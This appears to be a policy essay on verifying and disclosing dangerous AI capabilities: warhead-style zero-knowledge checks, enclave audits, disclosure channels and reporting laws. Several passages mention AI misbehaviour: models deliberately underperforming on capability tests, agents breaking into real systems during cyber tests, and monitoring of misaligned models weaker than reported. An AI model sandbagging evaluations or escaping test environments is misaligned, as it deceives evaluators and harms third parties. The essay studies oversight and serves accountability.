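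In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by building a barrier without digital electronics. It has about 500 parts, roughly a centimetre across, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium, used as a stand-in for a genuine weapon part, from depleted uranium, used as a stand-in for a fake. The team did not work out how to check the detector, the cables or the power supply, where someone could also hide a way to cheat.

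Checking an object against a fixed threshold has a further weakness. Once the two sides agree on the threshold, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. Similarly, AI developers who know the questions and the cut-off score in advance can train a model to score just below it.

### Marbles and warheads

Inspectors can compare each warhead with one they already trust instead of checking it against a threshold. Glaser, Barak and Goldston found a way to do this in which the equipment never records the secret measurements. They adapted it from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method in which one person convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* explains the idea with marbles.

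Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles, and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in those.

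Suppose each bag holds seven marbles and the last two buckets started with 613 each. Bob counts 620 in both, so he knows that the bags match. He can't work out that each bag held seven, because he never learned that the buckets started with 613. If one bag had held six, he would have counted 620 and 619. Alice could have hidden the difference by preparing one uneven pair of buckets, but this would have worked only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance.

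The full version for warheads appeared in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It replaces marbles with neutrons, which pass through some parts of a warhead more easily than others and so form a picture of its interior. An inspection would go like this:

1. The host presents several warheads, and claims that they are identical to a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. The inspector might have picked the reference at random from missiles in service.
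2. In private, the host loads sets of detectors with the negative of the warhead's picture. If a spot behind the warhead should register 300 neutrons and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads that spot with 700.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead.
4. The host shines a beam of neutrons through each warhead, and the detectors add the picture to its negative.
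5. If a warhead matches the negative, every spot shows about 1,000, exactly as if nothing had been in the way. If it doesn't match, a pattern appears.

To pass off a fake, the host would have to prepare a negative of the fake and hope the inspector put it behind the fake rather than the real warhead. With one fake and one reference warhead, the chance of this is one in two. The chance of it happening in five rounds out of five is one in 32, and Glaser (2015) gave the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

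Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea on small cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. They compared one matching arrangement and four altered ones with a reference, and found that the method could confirm a match and detect significant differences. They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection with ten objects, assuming that the detectors miss a real mismatch 10% of the time. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes and nine negatives to match. There is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector happens to pair everything correctly, and otherwise a 10% chance that the detectors miss the mismatch:

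chance of cheating undetected = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Repeating the test would lower that figure. But repetition is much more expensive with warheads than with computers, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They also note that a failed test leaks secrets. The edges of a slightly misaligned warhead appear in the picture, and if the neutron beam never switches on, the inspector sees the whole negative.

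Their most important objection is that the protocol proves only that all the objects are alike. Without a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts, the objects could all be equivalent to an empty container. The British and Norwegian researchers call this the initialization problem.

### Google's hidden circuits

A zero-knowledge proof has already been used to back up a first-stage signal. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team announced that a future quantum computer could break a widely used kind of encryption with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published the estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations the computer would perform. They hoped the news would persuade people to move to safer encryption. Babbush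 and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that they had published a proof partly because an unsupported claim could by itself frighten cryptocurrency owners and damage the currencies. They added that Google had also been in contact with the US government.

The proof uses a system that runs a program on a secret input and produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly. For instance, if the program adds two secret numbers and outputs five, anyone who checks the certificate learns the sum but not whether the numbers were two and three or one and four. Google's secret input was a circuit. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked each answer and counted the operations. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about a one-in-8,000 chance of passing.

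The certificate is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The program checked one central step of the attack, which a full attack would have to repeat many times. Google's estimate of the hardware needed also depends on assumptions about quantum computers that nobody has built yet, and the certificate doesn't cover those assumptions.

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof of an apparently even better circuit. The circuit didn't work as a quantum circuit, but Google's original verification software accepted the proof because Trail of Bits had exploited mistakes in Google's checking program. Google has since corrected the program, and its scientific claims stand. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) notes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. Trail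 of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program, so a developer that uses this method should keep the input secret but publish the checker.

The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, then published circuits that needed similar resources, after working out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, a member of the Google team, congratulated him and concluded that Google should simply have published its own. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) argued that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem (an attention hazard) and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find (an idea hazard). He added that criminals and spies can also learn from the proof whom to threaten.

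Gidney seems too harsh in calling the proof's benefits negligible, because the proof gave outsiders a reason to believe the warning before anyone had published a comparable circuit. But his objections are stronger for a weapons capability, because a proof also makes an announcement more convincing to attackers. In the earlier example, one reported hit raised the estimated chance that a hazardous route was feasible from 10% to 50%. If a proof could cut the rate of false hits from 10% to 1%, the same announcement would raise that estimate to about 91%. Larkmoor might therefore do better to show such a proof only to the ministry.

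### Testing a model inside an enclave

A similar proof could in principle show that a particular AI model gave a particular answer. But a model performs so many calculations that proving them all is orders of magnitude slower than other ways of checking, according to Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) in *Attestable Audits*. They instead used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running in the enclave.

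An enclave lets a developer and a tester work together without trusting each other. Each first checks the attestation to make sure that the enclave will run only the agreed software. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions and the scoring program. The enclave runs the test without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. It releases a single overall result, with a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. Members of the public who later use the model through another enclave can check that it is the one that was tested.

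Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud computers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training). They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, storing each parameter in four binary digits instead of the usual 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic language.

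| | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model on an ordinary processor | Full model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At those speeds, a test of ten million tokens would take 63 days in one enclave and about 14 hours on the graphics chip. Most of the delay comes from using ordinary processors rather than from the enclave itself. Newer graphics chips can run enclaves too, and Schnabl and colleagues expect them to bring the extra cost down to about five times that of normal use. The largest models need many such chips working together, which the technology did not yet support in 2025.

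The compressed model's lower score matters more than the price. In this trial, it scored 7.5 percentage points below the full model on general knowledge. An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. A developer that tested a compressed model for dangerous capabilities could therefore get a genuine certificate for a score below the threshold, even though the full model might score above it.

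Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would give a reader more reason to believe the score, but it would also increase the risk of theft, because breaking into any one enclave would expose the model and the questions.

Earlier work by the open-source group OpenMined had also used enclaves for evaluation, though Schnabl and colleagues thought that work was hard to reproduce or apply more widely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators could rely on them at scale. Some enclave systems, for example, require all the parties to be online at the same time.

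### A verified test can still be a bad test

If the technology improves enough, Larkmoor could test Heron in an enclave, using questions that the ministry chose and the company never saw. The ministry would then know that Heron took the agreed test and got the reported score, but not whether the questions were any good. A certificate that Heron had completed the harmless stand-in tasks would not persuade Larkmoor's fifth biologist, who thought them too easy.

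Enclaves are also best suited to automated questions, the weakest kind of evidence, because they run a fixed program. The British institute advises against basing strong claims on such questions. Expert testers adapt their approach to what a model has just done, sometimes over several weeks. An enclave could record such a session and sign the record, but the signature would not show whether more skilled testers would have got further.

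For this reason, a verified high score is stronger evidence than a verified low one. If Heron solves a hard problem under controlled conditions, it can solve that problem, whatever anyone thinks of the testers. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, or Heron may have recognized the test and underperformed on purpose. Unfortunately, companies have the most reason to want certificates for low scores, which they could show to customers and regulators.

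AI evaluation has a similar initialization problem. An attestation identifies the model that was tested, but it can't show that the company has no stronger model elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors deal with their version of the problem partly by choosing their reference warhead from missiles in service, where a fake would be useless to the host. An AI evaluator could similarly insist on testing the version that the company's staff use every day, since the company would be reluctant to weaken it.

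People would still have to judge whether the questions were hard enough and whether the testers had tried hard enough. These judges could be outside specialists who read the harmless tasks, or evaluators who work inside the company and watch the testing. The technical methods can help by making it harder to misreport the record while they argue. For example, Larkmoor could publish a separate hash for each of the five biologists' opinions on the day it receives them. If it later told the ministry that its experts had been unanimous, the fifth biologist could release his opinion with its random number, and anyone could check that the company had received it.

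## Who is told, when, and under what duty

A sealed report or a secure test is only useful if someone receives the result. So far Larkmoor has chosen its own recipients, and no rule has required it to tell anyone. Researchers have suggested ways to settle those choices before a dangerous finding occurs. By late 2026, companies and governments had built parts of a system for doing this, but most of the duties they created applied to events other than the one Larkmoor faces.

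### Passing Heron through a coordinator

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts the routine for software flaws to AI models. Its central idea is a coordinator, an office in the US government that would collect reports of capabilities useful to attackers or defenders and pass them to whoever could respond. The proposal covers only American companies and agencies, so suppose for the moment that Larkmoor is American. Its finding about Heron would travel like this:

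1. Larkmoor, the finder, sends the coordinator a standard form. The form identifies the company and the model, says how sensitive the report is, and describes the evaluations, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which rivals might want to steal.
2. The coordinator confirms that the finding concerns biology, judges how urgent it is, and sends it to a standing group of agencies responsible for biological threats.
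3. The agency leading that group, probably the Defense Department or the health department, checks the finding and brings in others, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If hundreds or thousands of lives could be at risk, the matter goes up to the president and the National Security Council.
4. The group works with defenders outside government. DNA suppliers might improve their screening, vaccine researchers might start work on countermeasures, and Larkmoor might agree to check who its customers are.

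The proposal calls for a full account of the evaluations, but also for the coordinator to receive only what it needs to sort reports. These aims conflict for Heron, because a full account would include the prompts and transcripts. Larkmoor could reasonably hold those back until the biology group asked for them.

Larkmoor had planned to start with a one-sentence public statement. Under the proposal, defenders would get the details in private and have as long as possible to respond before the public heard anything. A private report creates no attention hazard unless it leaks. However, a hospital or laboratory outside the group would learn nothing until someone inside thought to tell it. The 9/11 Commission found the same weakness in need-to-know rules.

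The coordinator would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year. It would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or about 67 per employee at the upper end. Most reports would come from five to ten leading companies, and the office could give priority to senders it already knew. The estimate of report volume dates from before AI tools began flooding software maintainers with invalid reports, so the real number could be much higher.

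The proposal includes two invented cases. In the first, a company reports that its model can break into critical infrastructure. Agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. In the second, academics discover that a biological design tool has become dangerous, and others could have a similar tool within six to 12 months. The proposal lists measures taken in response, including better DNA screening and vaccine research, but does not state whether they arrive in time. Larkmoor's ministry would face the same uncertainty with about six months to prepare.

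### Why reports did not arrive

Interviews with 66 experts for the proposal revealed several reasons a finder in 2024 might keep quiet. Companies feared the government would leak their trade secrets. A tester who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might be breaking the law, and so might one who carried out an illegal act to prove that a model could help with it. Employees and outside evaluators had no specific legal protection if they reported a danger, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies were also unsure whether competition law allowed them to share test results with one another.

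There was no obvious office to report to and no deadline for reporting. The proposal warns that finders without a trusted channel may go public too early and accidentally alert attackers. It also points out that no one was responsible for settling disagreements between a company and its evaluators about how serious a finding was. At Larkmoor, for example, the fifth biologist's objection would have been filed with no one to rule on it.

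Even a report that reached the government might not have led to any action. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report test results to the Commerce Department, but the office that received them was not set up to share them widely with other agencies. Some capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people, were no agency's specific responsibility. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order on cyber capabilities gives the National Security Agency some of a coordinator's duties, but it doesn't cover a finding like Larkmoor's.

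### Reporting the steps before the threshold

Larkmoor recorded its hit only six months before rivals were likely to catch up. In December 2024, Pistillo and Stix proposed that companies report much earlier. They would break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it depends on. They compare these to the skills of a burglar, who can't open a vault without knowing how to pick a lock, or pick a lock without being able to hold the tools.

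Developers and governments would agree on these skills and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A company would report each skill to its national AI safety institute as soon as its own tests detected it, and the institute would guard the information more closely as the skills approached the red line. Heron's developer might first have reported that an early version could explain ordinary laboratory procedures, later that it could find the mistakes in them, and then that it could plan several weeks' work for a team. The institute might mark the first report as sensitive and classify the last.

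Pistillo and Stix chose the institutes as recipients because the institutes' staff understand AI and do not compete with the companies. Most institutes also cannot punish companies, so a company can be frank with them. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it enforces the law as well as studying models. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating its investigators from the staff who receive reports, or borrowing the rule from cartel cases that the first company to come forward with enough evidence pays no fine.

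Earlier reports would have given the ministry much more time. But if the reports leak, each new zone gives attackers another yes-or-no answer to combine with the others. The list of skills is also an information hazard in some fields. Pistillo and Stix illustrate their method with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, and publishing the list of skills it requires does little harm. An attacker with a detailed list for biological weapons would know what to learn and in what order, so the companies and institutes would have to keep that list secret while still using it for tests.

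The method also assumes that a model can't reach a later skill without the earlier one. This holds for the burglar, but AI models often succeed at difficult tasks while failing at ones people find easy. A model could therefore reach the red line without triggering every warning on the way.

### What one country's institute may tell another's

Pistillo and Stix propose that safety institutes alert one another when a model reaches one of these precursor skills, as long as the receiving institute can protect the information. The British institute had already set a small precedent in 2024 by giving its American counterpart the results of its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

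Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, is more cautious. (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute. Both institutes have since changed their names.) Thurnherr asks two questions about anything the British or American institute might send to the wider international network of institutes: could it contain a company's secrets, and could a leak help someone misuse AI or build a more powerful model? The answers produce three groups:

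- The institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute by default.
- They should decide case by case about detailed test methods, forecasts of future capabilities, and evaluation results after a model's release.
- They should for now hold back results from before a release, early access to models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and the companies' own secrets, though they might share some of these with a close ally.

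Heron is unreleased, so its results belong in the last group. The institutes would therefore tell a health ministry in a third country nothing before the launch. Thurnherr's main reason is that a company may stop sharing secrets with an institute that passes them on, and the institute often has no power to demand them. A leaked result could also create an attention hazard.

The two proposals therefore conflict over findings made before a model's release, when a warning is most valuable. Pistillo and Stix suggest addressing this with tearlines, the releasable summaries that intelligence agencies write. Without naming Larkmoor or passing on any results, the British institute could tell the third country's ministry that a new model may soon help people make biological weapons, and that the ministry should review its stocks and laboratories. The ministry would have to trust the institute's judgement,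 but it could begin its review.

### What companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, whose biology tiers sort evaluation details by who may see them, also runs a channel for companies to share such details. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate those models, and "capabilities of concern", including help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

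Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models or improving their safeguards. This partly addresses the worry that rivals would exploit a warning. If Larkmoor belonged, it could tell five or six competitors which capability to test for, and they could not lawfully use that information to improve their products. The restriction would be hard to enforce, though, because a researcher who has learned that a method works can't forget it when moving to another project.

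The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It says the exchange helped firms make their models safer, but gives no figures for how much they shared or how often. None of its specific examples involves a company warning the others that a model had crossed a hazard threshold. The Forum also planned a trial with non-member companies, and in May it was still exploring how to share with governments.

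The May paper argues that governments should keep this voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, because companies will say less to their peers if doing so could trigger a legal duty. The Forum would also leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, because very broad duties could overwhelm officials with unimportant reports. Both arguments are reasonable, but they come from an association of the companies that would have to report. Under the Forum's approach, a government might hear about a warning sign only after six companies had discussed it.

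### What companies promise governments

Companies also make promises in their safety frameworks. In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less on the criterion for how firmly the company promised to share information with governments and other companies.

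Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest, at 90%. In the version that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protections stronger than the company's basic level, and to share worrying weapons capabilities with safety institutes and the Forum. G42 promised its own government more detail than it would publish. Google DeepMind scored 50% and said it aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to overall public safety, which leaves the company to decide what counts as material and whom to tell. OpenAI scored 10% because it mentioned working with governments without saying what it would share. It did not promise to alert anyone outside the company if a model reached its Critical level.

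None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. Without breaking its own policy, a company could therefore have allowed an independent test and then stopped the tester from publishing the result.

SaferAI scored what the companies wrote, not what they did. OpenAI may well tell officials more than its framework requires, and G42 faces less pressure to keep an ambitious promise if it isn't building the most capable models. Companies can also withdraw these promises. Between February and August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. A ministry that plans around such a promise should check that the company's current framework still contains it.

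### What the law requires

By December 2026, California and the European Union had legal reporting duties in force, and New York's were due to start in January 2027. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and they can meet many of these duties by following its code of practice.

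| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: incidents | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | These reports are exempt from public-records requests |
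| SB 53: risk assessments | Release of a new model; also its use inside a large company | The public on release; the same state office for internal use | On release; every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, for internal use | From the public report: trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents much like California's | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Grounds similar to California's |
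| EU AI Act: notification | A model has, or will have, "high-impact capabilities" | European Commission | Two weeks | The Commission must protect confidential information |
| EU code: model report | Release of a model in the EU | The EU's AI Office | On release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Only what national security law requires; the public summary can omit more |
| EU code: serious incidents | Deaths, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious security breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission must protect confidential information |

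None of these rules requires a developer to report a test result just because it crosses a hazard threshold. California's incident rule mostly applies only after someone has been harmed. Europe's two-week notification rule covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A developer will usually know that before testing the model, so the notice need not mention biology. Pistillo and Stix nevertheless treat the notification as a duty to report a dangerous capability.

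Suppose all these rules applied to Larkmoor, which finds its hit six weeks before it plans to release Heron. The finding is not an incident, so no incident deadline starts. The next quarterly summary to California's emergency office might come after the release, and because it covers only risks from using the model inside the company, it might omit a finding about what customers could do with Heron. On release, Larkmoor would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and send the AI Office a much fuller report. It could therefore follow every rule without telling any government about the finding for six weeks.

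If Larkmoor then decided that Heron was too dangerous to release, the reports tied to release would never fall due, so the law would require the least from the company when its finding was most alarming. The ministry would still need to prepare, with rivals six months from building a similar model. A duty that started when a company recorded a crossing would close this gap, whatever the company later did with the model. The EU's deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for reporting exploited software flaws show that lawmakers can require early, incomplete reports.

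California's law lets Larkmoor employees who assess these risks report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and it bars the company from punishing them for it. That closes one of the gaps identified in 2024, but the protection covers employees, so the five outside biologists probably could not rely on it.

The state's redaction rule also suits two-stage disclosure. A company that removes something from a public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator could examine it. But the law doesn't require anyone to check the redactions when they are made, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its AI Office sees the fuller text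 from the start.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term now for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

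These deadlines cover who audits a company and don't determine whom the company must warn. An auditor could still help by asking why a recorded threshold crossing had not been reported further. How useful the audits are will depend heavily on the standards, which may come a month after the companies have chosen their auditors.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company doesn't have to wait for a report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

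In November OpenAI announced arrangements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
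| Can the company stop a report? | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Can it remove text? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, if the information is confidential |
| Can it delay publication? | No such right announced | It can ask |

This is clear progress from when SaferAI found that no company had promised not to interfere with evaluators' reports. But the companies invited these evaluators in and could presumably end the arrangements, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The right to remove confidential information could also become very broad if the company decides what is confidential. The proposal for embedded assessments would guard against this by having the evaluators tell readers whether the removed text affects their conclusions.

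METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows why that matters. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess, published on 20 October, was that this was right, but mostly because of the limits of the models' abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

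METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, and the review concerned AI systems misbehaving, not people misusing them to build weapons. But the redactions made the monitoring look better, and readers of the public version could not have found that out for themselves.

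The review appeared about three months after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied. That is reasonable for a careful check of a regular report, but it would use up half the time Larkmoor's ministry has. An inside evaluator could help more by sending the ministry a short note as soon as it agreed that a model had crossed a threshold, and publishing its full review later.

### One fault, four announcements

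A 2026 failure at a testing company used by several AI developers showed that no one was coordinating disclosure. In May, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real computer systems during cyber tests run by Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI said that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the live internet, although its models had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue.

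The public learned about it in stages, through OpenAI's announcement, Irregular's account and Anthropic's revised count. The dates for all three come from Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to Irregular.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models broke into three organizations |
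| 4 August | OpenAI describes its incidents in Irregular's tests |
| 6 August | News outlets report Meta's incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own explanation |
| 9 September | Anthropic raises its count from three incidents to four |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini broke into three companies' systems |

On 7 August, after Meta's announcement and six weeks before Google's confirmation, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had been affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer because its investigation was still under way. Irregular later said that it had already told the developers concerned by then.

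The separate announcements made the events look like a series, as if models were breaking out of one laboratory after another. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before, and a week later Maundrill's (2026) headline, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, added Meta to the list. As Constantin points out, a single badly configured test is much stronger evidence of how companies manage a supplier than of models escaping. The break-ins were real and the victims had reason to be angry, but the four reports described the same fault, so they were not independent evidence. Threshold signals from developers that share an evaluator could also be mistaken for independent evidence.

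All four companies belonged to the Forum's sharing agreement. They may have discussed the problem privately, but the agreement does not provide for a joint public statement, and a supplier's faulty test does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of information it covers. California's incident rule probably did not apply either, because there were no reported deaths or injuries. In the EU, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The European Commission may soon test that argument. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

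A coordinator could have handled this much as CERT/CC handles a flaw that affects several vendors. Irregular would have filed one report in July, the coordinator would have contacted all four developers and the organizations their models had broken into, and everyone would have agreed on a date for one announcement. The seven-week gap could have arisen without any company lying or breaking a rule, if each decided for itself when it was ready.

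### Who sees a new model first

Governments can have the same trouble. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

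Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, says the companies did not object. Anthropic then limited the British institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Less than three weeks after the first reports, the administration reversed itself and again allowed American developers to give the institute early access, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

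The security argument has some force, because it makes sense to repair weaknesses that a new model can find in American networks before more people can use the model. Thurnherr also says governments should share early access only with great care. But British networks run much of the same software, and the British institute's evaluation of the first Mythos model had shown that it was more than an ordinary recipient. Excluding the institute would have removed one of the few checks on both the company and the US government.

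A fixed head start would have met most of the American concern. If US officials had each new model for 14 days before British testers received it, they could begin urgent repairs, and the British could plan their own work. An informal request that the White House can make in September and drop in October gives neither side that certainty. Larkmoor could keep its own ministry out of the British institute's position if it sets the order and dates of its briefings in writing before it has a result that one government would like to keep to itself.

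## The December 2026 warning about cryptography

In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government privately, and American agencies warned the public on 2 December. By 8 December, neither the companies nor the agencies had named the affected algorithms or explained how the models found the weaknesses.

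This is probably the closest anyone has come to fully trying two-stage disclosure for an AI finding. It is an imperfect example because the companies did not say whether any model had crossed a hazard threshold, and they reported specific weaknesses, much as a security researcher reports a software flaw. But pre-release tests of the models' capabilities revealed the weaknesses, and the public received only a warning while a few chosen recipients received more information.

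### The cryptography at stake

Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a key and check each other's identity, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as the public knows, extremely hard to solve. Three families of methods matter here:

- RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.
- Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve. It works with shorter keys than RSA, and it secures much of the web's traffic and most cryptocurrency wallets.
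- Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, use it because it should resist quantum computers.

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them when somebody does. Governments and companies had therefore already begun moving to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish. The most important systems had earlier deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures.

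Defenders therefore already had a fix before the companies made their finding. In a first-stage signal, the companies could simply advise them to carry out their existing plans sooner. Developers with a biology finding seldom have such advice ready.

### Who told whom

The private stage began in the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

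On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The excerpt in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) shows that Chen's list of sensitive fields covered the mathematics behind all three cryptographic families, so readers could not tell which one OpenAI was worried about.

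The official disclosures followed within a week.

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | What they disclosed | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the NSA and CAISI | Fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Everything, from the public |
| 30 November | Anthropic told everyone | Separate results on lattices, in full | The model that found them |
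| 2 December | The NSA told operators of classified and military networks, in a public advisory | AI companies had found something that affects cryptography in use; operators should switch at once | The companies' names and what they had found |
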